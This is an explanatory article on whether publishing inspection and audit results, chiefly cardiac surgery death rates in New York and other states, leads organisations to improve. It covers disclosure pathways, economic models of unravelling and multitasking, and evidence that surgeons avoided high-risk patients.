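# Does publishing inspection and audit results make organisations improve?

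## What publishing an inspection result is meant to do

Public disclosure means releasing an identified organisation's inspection, audit or performance results to anyone who wants them. Governments publish results for hospitals, schools, nursing homes and factories, as do newspapers, employers and private raters. The results may appear as a report card, which summarises how named providers performed on set measures, or as a league table, which ranks providers by score. Florence Nightingale published hospital death rates in the mid-nineteenth century, but the modern practice dates from around 1990, when New York State began to release the death rates of its heart surgery units. Supporters of disclosure argue that people have a right to know and that publicity makes organisations better. Researchers can test the second claim, which also motivates proposals to publish assessments of frontier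 AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

St. Peter's Hospital in Albany, New York, is an example of the improvement that publishing results is meant to produce. In 1991 its death rate after coronary bypass surgery was significantly above the state average, even after adjusting for how ill its patients were. With help from the state health department, the hospital's staff traced the problem to emergency cases. They had been spending too little time stabilising these patients before surgery, and they used the balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart, less than other hospitals did, so they changed their practice. *'Managed competition'* (1997), an article based on an interview with Mark Chassin, the state's former health commissioner, reports that 11 of 42 emergency bypass patients died in 1992 and none of 54 died in 1993. Luck alone is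 unlikely to explain the drop, because if the risk had stayed at 11 in 42, the chance of 54 survivors in a row would have been less than one in ten million. But this is one hospital, picked for its success, and the two counts don't account for how sick the patients were in each year.

Many people could have acted on the hospital's figure. Patients could have chosen another hospital, and cardiologists could have referred them to one. Employers and insurers, who buy care in bulk, could have dropped the hospital from their lists. A reporter could have written about it, a nurse could have moved to another local hospital, the board could have summoned the chief executive, and the regulator could have threatened to close the unit. According to Chassin, patients and purchasers in New York did almost nothing. Journalists did rather more. The first press stories annoyed Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono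 (1996, *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*) by ranking hospitals on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point. The newspaper *Newsday* sued for the records of individual surgeons and printed them. At St. Peter's, the managers, the staff and the health department acted on the figure. Chassin doubted that publication would have been enough without the department's help in finding out what was wrong.

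### Two pathways and a motive

Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, sorted the possible responses to published results into two pathways. In the selection pathway, improvement comes from users moving to better performers. In the change pathway, it comes from organisations changing what they do, whether or not users move.

Selection can help patients without making any organisation better. Suppose two hospitals treat 500 patients each, and 2 per cent die at one and 4 per cent at the other, for a total of 30 deaths. If 250 patients switch to the safer hospital, there will be 25 deaths, although neither hospital has done anything differently. The worse hospital may then improve to win its patients back, in which case selection has led to change.

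For any of this to happen, users have to see the report before they choose, understand it, believe it and have a better option with room for them. Emergency patients usually have no choice. Even patients with time to choose may have few options. In south central Wisconsin, more than 85 per cent of the doctors in one employer group's area belonged to organisations whose members practised at a single hospital, so their patients had to change doctor to change hospital. Berwick and colleagues thought that the people who could drive improvement by choosing lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to do it.

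The change pathway works only if somebody in charge learns something from the result, wants to act on it, finds the cause and has the people and money to put it right. A death rate alone gives little guidance on what to fix; the staff at St. Peter's had to trace theirs to the way emergencies were handled. *Public Reporting as a Quality Improvement Strategy* (2011), a research plan from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), says providers need "actionable" measures, meaning ones that relate to practices they can change or believe they can change. Berwick and colleagues found that hospitals did not have enough capacity to lead such change, and concluded that neither pathway worked reliably in health care at the time.

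In *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) give three possible reasons why a hospital would act on published results: fear of losing market share, concern for reputation, and professional norms that make feedback sufficient by itself. Their evidence, from trials and surveys in Wisconsin, favoured reputation, which can matter to a hospital even if its patients stay put. Reputational pressure is the wish of managers and professionals not to look like poor performers. Pride is part of it, but a bad reputation also costs money because it makes doctors and nurses harder to recruit and may put off donors. Donations to the hospitals in the Wisconsin study averaged $250,000 a year per hospital.

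Reputational pressure is best understood as one driver of the change pathway, since it works by getting the organisation to change what it does. Some writers count it as a third pathway. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, do so because they define the change pathway more narrowly, as improvement motivated only by altruism and professionalism. Improvement of that kind would not require publication, because inspectors could send the hospital its results confidentially.

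In an earlier article, *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Hibbard and her co-authors argued that a report can threaten a reputation only if it circulates widely and readers can easily pick out the good and bad performers. The Wisconsin report they studied, *QualityCounts*, listed 24 hospitals in order of performance, with a colour band across the best. It went out inside the Madison newspaper and to employees' homes. By contrast, the publishers of Scotland's hospital outcome reports insisted that the figures were not a league table and did little to spread them. Bevan and Hamblin cite evaluations in which hospital staff rarely used them. They also argue that a report needs sequels, so that everyone can see who has improved, but *QualityCounts* never had one.

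### What goes into a published result, and who orders it

Published results take several forms. An inspector's finding records what an outsider saw on a visit. An outcome, such as a death rate or an exam result, records what happened to the people the organisation served. An organisation's own figures, on staffing for instance, are cheap to gather, but it has an interest in making them look good. A composite grade combines several measures into one mark. England's star ratings, for example, gave each health service trust, the body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service, between zero and three stars based on a few key targets and a longer scorecard. A star rating is easy to understand but doesn't show which part of the service is poor.

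The categories overlap more than they seem to. Most published death rates come from the hospital's own data, and their value depends on who checks them. New York's health department compared each hospital's list of patients with a separate statewide database to make sure none were missing, and audited a sample against the medical records. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes how the state data centre in Massachusetts reviews every heart surgery case with a bad outcome and a sample of the others.

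A law or a regulator may require publication, but some results are published without any requirement. Massachusetts compels hospitals that perform heart surgery to submit their data. Australia requires public hospitals, but not private ones, to report to its *MyHospitals* website (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021, *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*). Organisations with a choice can stay out when their results are bad, so a voluntary scheme may make the field look better than it is. Private raters need no permission if the data are already public. ProPublica's journalists produced a scorecard of individual surgeons, and an employers' purchasing cooperative produced *QualityCounts* from state records. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven American communities where employers had drawn up a hospital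 report card, and found that the two sides disagreed about goals, methods and whether to release the report card.

### Separating publicity from what comes with it

A new disclosure scheme usually brings other changes with it. Someone has to start measuring, which may itself reveal a problem. The organisation usually sees its own results, often in more detail than the public does. Penalties or rewards may follow. In England, the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing the job, while a trust with three stars gained more freedom to run itself. Any of these changes, or publication itself, could explain a later improvement in services, and a government deciding whether to publish needs to know which one did.

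Ontario introduced confidential reporting before public reporting. Its hospitals received no reports on deaths after bypass surgery from 1991 to 1993, confidential reports from 1994 to 1998, and public reports from 1999. Guru and colleagues (2006) found that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 29 per cent between the first period and the second, but fell no further once the reports were public. Their study is one of the 27 reviewed in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016). The hospitals may have used up the easy gains by 1999, so the result does not prove that publicity is useless. But a researcher who compared only the first and last periods would have attributed the whole fall to publicity. The Wisconsin researchers avoided this problem by comparing the hospitals in the public report with one group that received a private report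 and another that received none.

Death rates may also fall after publication simply because medicine is improving. Researchers usually account for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that was not. Suppose deaths fall from 6 to 4 per 100 operations in a state that starts publishing, and from 6 to 5 in a neighbouring state that doesn't publish. In a before-and-after study, publication would appear to save two lives per 100 operations. Subtracting the neighbour's improvement reduces the estimate to one. This estimate depends on the assumption that death rates in the two states would have changed by the same amount without publication.

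Subtracting the background trend can change the conclusion about whether publication worked. In Cleveland, where a local programme published hospital death rates in the early 1990s, Rosenthal and colleagues (1997) found that deaths from most of the conditions they studied fell afterwards. Clough and colleagues (2002) compared Cleveland with the rest of Ohio and found no clear difference between the two declines. In New York, deaths among older bypass patients fell by 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationwide, so the national trend could account for more than half of the fall but not all of it. Of the 27 studies in Campanella and colleagues' review, 14 compared hospitals only with their own past.

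### Comparing like with like

Hospitals that take the sickest patients will lose more of them. Risk adjustment corrects an outcome for how difficult the cases were, so that providers can be compared. A statistician uses the records of all the patients in a state to estimate each one's chance of dying, given age and illnesses, and adds up those chances to get the number of deaths to expect at each hospital. The risk-adjusted rate is then:

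risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Adjusting death rates for how ill patients were can show that the hospital with the higher raw rate is the better one. In an invented example, two hospitals each perform 500 operations in a state where 3 per cent of patients die. The first has 20 deaths, a raw rate of 4 per cent, but its patients were so ill that the model predicted 25. Its adjusted rate is 20/25 × 3, or 2.4 per cent. The second has 12 deaths, a raw rate of 2.4 per cent, but its patients were healthier and the model predicted 8, so its adjusted rate is 12/8 × 3, or 4.5 per cent.

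Some analysts instead match a hospital's patients with similar patients treated elsewhere. In *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality*, 5.29 per cent of one hospital's surgical patients died within 30 days, compared with 3.73 per cent of matched patients who had the same operations at well-resourced hospitals.

Adjusting for patients' health can also make an apparent benefit of publication disappear. Moscucci and colleagues (2005), also included in Campanella and colleagues' review, compared deaths after angioplasty in New York and in Michigan, which did not require publication. Angioplasty opens blocked heart arteries without open surgery. The raw death rates were 0.83 per cent in New York and 1.54 per cent in Michigan. Once the researchers allowed for patients' other illnesses, the difference was no longer significant. New York's patients were healthier, possibly because its doctors were turning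 sicker patients away.

### Better scores without better service

Risk avoidance means turning away difficult cases to protect a published score. Koumjian, a California heart surgeon with a published death rate of 7.5 per 100 operations, told KFF Health News for *Calif. Hits Nerve By Singling Out Cardiac Surgeons* that he was reconsidering whether to take complicated cases, because he could not go on being labelled a bad surgeon. California had already risk-adjusted that rate. In principle, adjustment removes the temptation to refuse hard cases by giving surgeons credit for them, but only as far as the model captures what makes a case hard and the surgeon trusts the model. Even adjusted surgical death rates leave out patients whom every surgeon refuses.

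Inflation means that an organisation reports better figures than the true ones on measures it supplies itself. If the second invented hospital exaggerated its patients' illnesses until the model's expected deaths rose from 8 to 12, its adjusted rate would drop from 4.5 per cent to the state average of 3 per cent, even though the number of actual deaths would still be 12. New York's auditors looked for such errors and found no significant difference between the expected death rates they calculated from the medical records and those based on the hospitals' submissions.

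Organisations also tend to shift effort towards what the score measures and away from what it leaves out, which economists call the multitasking problem. A hospital could move its best nurses to the heart unit, whose death rate the state publishes, and leave another ward short of nurses. Bevan and Hamblin credit Nightingale with foreseeing three weaknesses of published death rates: poor allowance for the type of patient, manipulation of the data, and reliance on a single measure.

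Published results can mislead by chance, even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose a surgeon has a true death rate of 3 per cent and does 50 operations a year. In about one year in five no patients will die, and in nearly as many years three or more will, which is a rate of at least 6 per cent. Publishing a single year's figure would therefore often lead to misclassification, which means placing someone in the wrong rating band because of chance or faulty measurement. For this reason New York decided in 1992 to name only surgeons with at least 200 operations at one hospital over three years. Chance also means that a hospital will usually look better the year after its worst one, whatever its managers do, and a researcher who follows only the worst performers can easily mistake that for a response to publicity.

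## What economic theory predicts

Staying out of a voluntary scheme won't help an organisation with bad results if everyone assumes that those who stay out have bad results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will reveal its quality without being legally required to. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, governments would not need to make anyone publish.

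### Why silence should give a bad seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of boxes of apples. The buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. A seller with three apples could truthfully claim at least three, so the buyer concludes that a silent seller has none. By the same reasoning, a claim of at least six means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer's suspicion is enough to make the seller reveal the true number, even though the seller has no competitors.

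Suppose sellers come in five quality levels, in equal numbers, and buyers pay one dollar for each level of quality they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect level 3 and pay everyone $3. Level 5 sellers can get $5 by publishing. Once they do, the average quality of the silent sellers falls to 2.5, which gives level 4 sellers a reason to publish too.

| Levels still silent | Price a silent seller gets | Price the best of them would get by publishing |
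|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $3.00 | $5 |
| 1 to 4 | $2.50 | $4 |
| 1 to 3 | $2.00 | $3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1.50 | $2 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $1 |

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and chooses which to reveal. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he gains nothing by withholding it. Unlike most real buyers, they can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few facts. In that case, the salesman reveals the most favourable ones and the rest stay hidden.

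### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of economic research on publishing information about quality, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and calls many of them strong. The example with five levels of seller shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

This argument assumes, among other things, that publishing is free. If it costs $1.20, level 5 sellers still gain by publishing, and so do level 4 sellers, who keep $2.80 instead of the $2.50 they would get by staying silent with the three levels below. Level 3 sellers would keep only $1.80, less than the $2 they get by staying silent with levels 1 and 2, so unravelling stops there. A law compelling these three levels to publish could be wasteful, because each seller would spend $1.20 while buyers would pay the same total as before, divided differently among sellers.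 Dranove and Jin cite a proof by Jovanovic (1982) that when cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure costs society more than it is worth.

Sellers must also know their own quality, and buyers must know that they know it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses what happens when tests are sometimes inconclusive. Suppose half of the sellers at each level have no usable result and so have to stay silent. Sellers at levels 1 and 2 who do have a result can then hide it by staying silent too. Out of 100 sellers, 50 would be silent because they have no result, and their quality would average 3. Another 20 would be silent to hide a poor result. Buyers would expect a quality of about 2.6 from a silent seller, which is higher than the actual quality of those 20. Compulsory publication has a drawback here too, since a company that must publish every test may run fewer.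 Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

Buyers may not be suspicious enough of silence. If they always assume that a silent seller is average, sellers at levels 1 and 2 can keep collecting $3 indefinitely. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the players who received no news trusted the silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers also need to know how bad the worst sellers are. Cigarette makers have a reason to withhold figures even if their own brand is less harmful than others, because the figures would alert smokers to the harm from all cigarettes.

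A good seller also needs to gain something from being known as good. A hospital with full wards and regulated prices can neither treat more patients nor charge them more. Dranove and Jin suggest this is why some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to accept report cards. Two competing firms may both stay silent if publishing would set off a price war. Using five levels also assumes that quality has a single scale and that all buyers want the same thing. When buyers also care about location, publishing quality can make them more willing to switch firms for a lower price, which discourages both good and bad firms from publishing.

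Both 1981 models also assume that sellers don't lie. If nobody checks, a level 1 seller can claim to be level 5. Dranove and Jin cite Edelman (2006), who studied TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy without much checking. He found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Grossman suggests warranties for quality that is hard to verify. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down. But hospitals almost never offer warranties.

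Sellers in real markets often withhold information about their products. Before a 1990 American law on nutrition labels took effect, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. Sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once the makers had to print it, so buyers can't have been assuming the worst about unlabelled bottles. Only about half of health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer, agreed to let their accrediting body publish their quality scores. Some submitted their data but told the accreditor not to publish it under their names, so cost was not the main obstacle. The insurers that published were better on average, but some that didn't were as good as some that did.

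Sellers in these models have fixed quality, so unravelling explains which sellers publish but not whether they improve. But a seller who could move from level 2 to level 4 would earn $2 more only if buyers could see the difference. Publication therefore gives sellers a reason to raise quality, or at least the part of it that the published score covers.

### Measured and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure and reward their output. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

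In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Take two tasks, with efforts t₁ and t₂, where the employer can measure only the first, and even that imperfectly:

measured result = t₁ + random error

pay = fixed wage + a × measured result

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has two tasks and earns a bonus only for the first. The worker puts more effort into that task until the bonus for one more unit of effort only just makes up for the added fatigue or lost time. The worker still does some of the second task, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind doing a certain amount of work. Dranove and Jin see publication as a similar incentive, because disclosing only some aspects of quality has much the same effect as paying for only some. For a hospital, the bonus would be the reputation or the patients it gains from a better score.

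What happens to the second task depends on how the two tasks interact in the worker's costs. A simple version of the cost, ignoring whatever satisfaction the work brings, is:

cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k t₁t₂

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive if effort on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. As long as the worker does some of both tasks, introducing a bonus changes their efforts by:

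change in t₁ = a ÷ (1 − k²)

change in t₂ = −k × a ÷ (1 − k²)

If k is 0.5 and the bonus rate is 3, effort on the measured task rises by 4 units and effort on the unmeasured task falls by 2. A hospital makes this kind of trade-off when it moves nurses from a general ward to its heart unit. If k is −0.5, effort on the measured task still rises by 4, but effort on the unmeasured task also rises, by 2. This is like a hospital buying better sterilising equipment to protect its heart patients, which makes other operations safer as well. Even when both tasks are good for patients, the effect on the unmeasured one depends on whether they compete for the same staff and money.

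A bonus may be worth having even when the tasks compete. With k at 0.5, the employer gains 4 units of measured work and loses 2 units of unmeasured work, and is worse off only if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of measured work. The best bonus shrinks as the lost work becomes more valuable, and it can fall to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it can do so in the case of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. If the builder has to divide the same time between all these tasks, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from the unmeasured work, so a fixed fee is best.

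An employer in this position can make the bonus smaller, or split the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A government that publishes death rates has less control because it can't decide how strongly newspapers, patients and hospital boards react. But it can choose what to measure, and the model implies that adding a measure of neglected work may do more good than making an existing one more precise. Dranove and Jin cite a study of nursing homes by Lu (2009), in which aspects of care that weren't published got worse after publication began.

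### Refusing the hard cases

Avoiding high-risk patients can improve a surgeon's score and still lead to more deaths. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients a year. Ninety have a 1 per cent risk of dying and ten have a 15 per cent risk, so on average 0.9 of the first group and 1.5 of the second will die, a total of 2.4 deaths a year. If the risk adjustment is accurate, the surgeon's expected deaths are also 2.4 and the score is average.

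If the formula misses part of what makes the ten cases hard and puts their risk at only 8 per cent, expected deaths fall to 0.9 + 0.8, or 1.7. The surgeon is as good as before, but the 2.4 deaths are now 41 per cent more than expected (2.4 ÷ 1.7 = 1.41). In a state where 3 per cent of patients die, the surgeon's published rate would be 4.2 per cent. The surgeon can bring it down to 3 per cent by refusing the ten patients, without operating any better.

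What happens to the ten refused patients depends on where they go. If nobody operates on them and their risk of dying is 25 per cent, an average of 2.5 will die each year instead of 1.5, even though the published figure improves. If they go to a better surgeon and their risk is only 10 per cent, an average of one will die each year instead of 1.5. If their risk without surgery is below 15 per cent, they are better off without the operation.

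*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients. One is that a surgeon who examines a patient will notice things that no database records, so the formula that adjusts results for patients' health can't account for them. Another is that a weak surgeon who takes only healthy patients is hard to tell from a good one, because the gap between good and bad surgeons is probably widest on the sickest patients.

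Their remaining reason applies even when the formula is right on average. The number of the surgeon's patients who die varies more from year to year because of the ten hard cases than because of the other ninety combined, and in about one year in twenty at least four of the ten will die. A surgeon who fears disgrace more than they value praise may decide that the hard cases aren't worth the risk. Publishing results for whole hospitals would reduce this problem. Dranove and Jin point out that a hospital's results cover more patients, and that a hospital can give its hardest cases to its best surgeons, who might avoid those cases if their individual results were published.

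### Predictions that data can test

If unravelling were complete, meaning that organisations already disclosed their quality voluntarily, a law requiring publication would change nothing. If some had stayed silent, they should turn out to be worse on average than those that disclosed, and should lose users once they have to publish. Users should respond mainly to results that differ from what they already believed, and perhaps not much even then. Jin and Sorensen (2006), cited by Dranove and Jin, estimated that published ratings led only 0.7 per cent of retired US federal employees to choose a different health plan.

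The multitasking model predicts that unmeasured care will get worse where it competes with measured care for the same staff, and get better where both depend on the same investment. Testing this requires records of care that the published score leaves out.

If surgeons avoid risky patients, the patients they operate on should become healthier on average, compared with surgical patients in places that don't publish, even though people with the disease are as ill as ever. Deaths after surgery would then fall without a matching fall among everyone who might have needed it. If surgeons were improving and refusing nobody, deaths should fall in both groups. A study that counts only patients who had surgery therefore can't distinguish avoidance from better surgery. Dranove and colleagues found evidence of avoidance in New York and Pennsylvania. To address this problem, they also followed elderly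 people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons' report cards should have little effect on who is admitted with one.

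## Cardiac surgery death rates with and without publication

Most research on publishing health care results concerns North American heart patients, as Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) note in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, a commentary on angioplasty reports. Much of it comes from New York, where deaths after bypass surgery fell steeply once the state began to count them. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall came from better surgery and how much from turning away sicker patients. They also disagree about whether publishing the figures had any effect beyond that of collecting them.

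### New York's reports

New York's health department began collecting the data in 1989. For every bypass patient, hospitals report who operated, whether the patient died in hospital, and which of about 40 conditions the patient had, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. According to *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004), the department works out each patient's expected risk using logistic regression, a formula in which each condition multiplies the odds of dying by a fixed amount. Suppose a patient with no other illnesses has a 2 per cent chance of dying, or odds of 2 to 98. If kidney failure doubles the odds, they become 4 to 98, a chance of 3.9 per cent. If an earlier heart operation doubles them again, the chance rises to 7.5 per cent.

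The first death rates for named hospitals appeared in *The New York Times* on 5 December 1990. According to *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011), New York State's health department had planned to release results for hospitals but not for surgeons. *Newsday* obtained the surgeons' rates through a lawsuit and printed them in December 1991. From 1992 the department published both every year, using one year of operations for hospitals and three for surgeons. The reports later fell behind, and the 1999 results did not come out until September 2002. Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for its hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

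Besides publicity, hospitals and surgeons with death rates far above New York's average faced a review by the state's cardiac advisory committee, which could ask them to stop operating for a time. Two hospitals suspended bypass surgery, one for four months and the other for a year.

In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) examined all 57,187 bypass operations at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent, from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent. Hannan and colleagues believed that the reporting programme had played a significant role in the decline. Chassin, the health commissioner, was a co-author, so officials were partly judging their own work.

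The adjusted death rate fell about twice as much as the raw one because the model rated the patients of 1992 as much sicker than those of 1989. The ratio of the raw rate to the adjusted rate rose from 0.84 in 1989 to 1.13 in 1992, which means that expected deaths per patient rose by about a third. Surgeons may have been taking on harder cases, but doctors may also have recorded illnesses more fully once those illnesses counted in a published score. The state's audits would catch invented illnesses but not more thorough note-taking.

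Publicity is also unlikely to explain the whole fall, because hospitals' results were public for only about half of the four years and surgeons' results for only the last year.

### Improvement without publication

Massachusetts did not publish surgical results in the early 1990s, but its death rate after bypass surgery still fell. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that the rate at the state's 12 heart surgery hospitals dropped from 4.7 per cent in 1990 to 3.5 per cent in 1992 and 3.3 per cent in 1994. After adjusting for patients' health, the fall was 35 per cent over the first two years and 42 per cent over all four, similar to the fall in New York, which did publish results. However, Massachusetts started from a higher rate, which may have left more room for improvement, and its administrative records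 contained less about patients' illnesses than New York's clinical records.

New York looks better in a comparison with the whole country. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. It found that deaths fell faster among New York's older patients than nationwide, and that by 1992 the state had the lowest risk-adjusted rate in the country. This doesn't contradict what Ghali and colleagues found, since a state can do better than the national average without doing better than Massachusetts. But the study period began in 1987, two years before New York collected its data and almost four before it published any. The comparison also can't separate the effect of publishing results from the effect of measuring them.

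Heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont measured their results without publishing them. *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (O'Connor and colleagues, 1996) describes how, in 1990 and 1991, all 23 surgeons in the region received data on their own outcomes, trained in quality improvement methods and visited other medical centres. In the 6,488 operations that followed, 74 fewer patients died than expected, a reduction of 24 per cent. The study had no comparison region, so some of this reduction may reflect the national trend.

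The region's surgeons kept the programme going. According to *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020), each hospital receives three reports a year with results for the region, the hospital and individual surgeons, who are not named. The surgeons' group also meets three times a year to review the figures. When the programme began, adjusted death rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 per cent between hospitals and from 2.2 to 9.3 per cent between surgeons. Across the region, deaths in hospital fell from 3.4 per cent in 1987–99 to 1.8 per cent in 2012–17, although patients' expected risk rose. However, the national rate in 2017 was also 1.8 per cent, so the long-term fall is weak evidence for the programme.

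Publicity played some part in Northern New England's improvement. Its surgeons kept their own results confidential, but they formed the group in 1987 and started measuring because the federal government had published hospital death rates for Medicare patients. They also chose to take part, and confidential feedback may work less well on surgeons who haven't.

In a later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues (2003) compared Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999. After adjustment for illness, the odds of dying were 34 per cent lower in New York and 21 per cent lower in Pennsylvania, which both published results, than in places without a reporting or improvement programme. These gaps stayed about the same throughout the six years, so they could be the lasting result of early improvement or could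 have existed before the reports. New Jersey was the only region to start its programme during the study, and the only one where the adjusted death rate fell significantly. That fits the idea that most of the gain comes early, but it is only one state.

### Counting patients who might have needed surgery

These death rates cover only people who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues studied everyone who might have needed it. Their Medicare records covered most older Americans who entered hospital between 1987 and 1994 with a heart attack (about 1.77 million patients) or for bypass surgery (about 970,000). They compared changes in New York from 1991 and Pennsylvania from 1993 with changes in all other states. Because New York's hospital reports came out before its surgeon reports, they repeated the analysis with a starting date of 1993 for both states.

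Among older patients who had a heart attack in 1994, 16 per cent had bypass surgery within a year. Dranove and colleagues used the cost of patients' hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill they had been beforehand, since sicker people should have had larger bills.

| Patients | Average hospital cost in the previous year, 1990 | The same, 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
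| Heart attack, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients' earlier medical bills rose by similar amounts everywhere. Among bypass patients, earlier bills fell in New York and Pennsylvania, the two publishing states, and stayed flat elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons in the two states were operating on healthier people. In neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass patients' earlier bills fell by only 1.6 per cent. After allowing for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated the shift in New York and Pennsylvania at between 3.7 and 5.3 per cent.

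Treatment after a heart attack changed too. Older patients in the publishing states became more likely to have bypass surgery, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1 per cent. All the additional operations went to patients who had not been in hospital in the previous year. The sicker patients, those who had been in hospital that year, had fewer angioplasties. Fewer patients also had surgery, angioplasty or a diagnostic catheter test within a day of arriving.

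The sicker patients then did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points more than among healthier patients, and their readmissions for another heart attack by about half a point more. Their death rate within a year rose by 0.8 points when the analysis assumed that the reports took effect in 1993 in both states, but it showed no clear rise when the analysis used the earlier date for New York. Healthier patients did slightly better, with 0.2 points fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by 3 to 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

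The study did find one benefit. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be in teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. This is consistent with what supporters of report cards hope for, that the patients with most to gain will find the best hospitals.

Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and found that the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Their records and method thus reproduced the improvement reported in New York. They attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients, since they found no such improvement among heart attack patients.

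### How far to trust the heart attack study

Hospital bills are a crude measure of illness. About 70 per cent of heart attack patients had no hospital costs in the previous year, so by this measure they were all equally healthy, even if some had badly blocked arteries. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues found in New York's clinical records that surgical patients were becoming sicker up to 1992, and Peterson and colleagues found rising risk among the state's older patients. Both findings conflict with Dranove and colleagues' explanation for the falling death rate, which depends on patients becoming healthier, although the studies cover different years and measure different things.

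It is also unclear what harmed the sicker patients. In the main comparison they were about as likely to have bypass surgery as before, so surgeons refusing to operate can't explain the harm. Dranove and colleagues suggested, as possible causes, fewer angioplasties, delays and other changes in care that their data did not record. But when they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with the three neighbouring states, sicker patients became about one percentage point less likely to have the surgery.

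Only New York and Pennsylvania published reports, so any other change in their heart care during the early 1990s could look like an effect of publication. Dranove and colleagues tested for this by using the neighbouring states as the comparison, and separately by allowing New York and Pennsylvania to have their own long-term trend. The worsening in heart failure among sicker patients still appeared in both tests, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant in either.

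The study also ends in 1994, too early to show what happened once weak surgeons had time to leave and hospitals to invest. Dranove and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits of such changes could eventually outweigh the harm. They suggested publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital would then gain nothing by refusing surgery to a heart attack patient, because the patient would count in its results either way.

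### Other evidence of avoidance

Many doctors said that they or their colleagues were avoiding risky patients. Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995 (*Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, 1996). Sixty-three per cent of the surgeons said they were less willing than before to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of the cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding a surgeon for them. The answers don't show how many patients went without surgery. Doctors who disliked the reports also had a reason to stress the harm, and 79 per cent of those surveyed thought the risk adjustment was inadequate. But surgeons had little to gain from admitting that they were turning sick people away.

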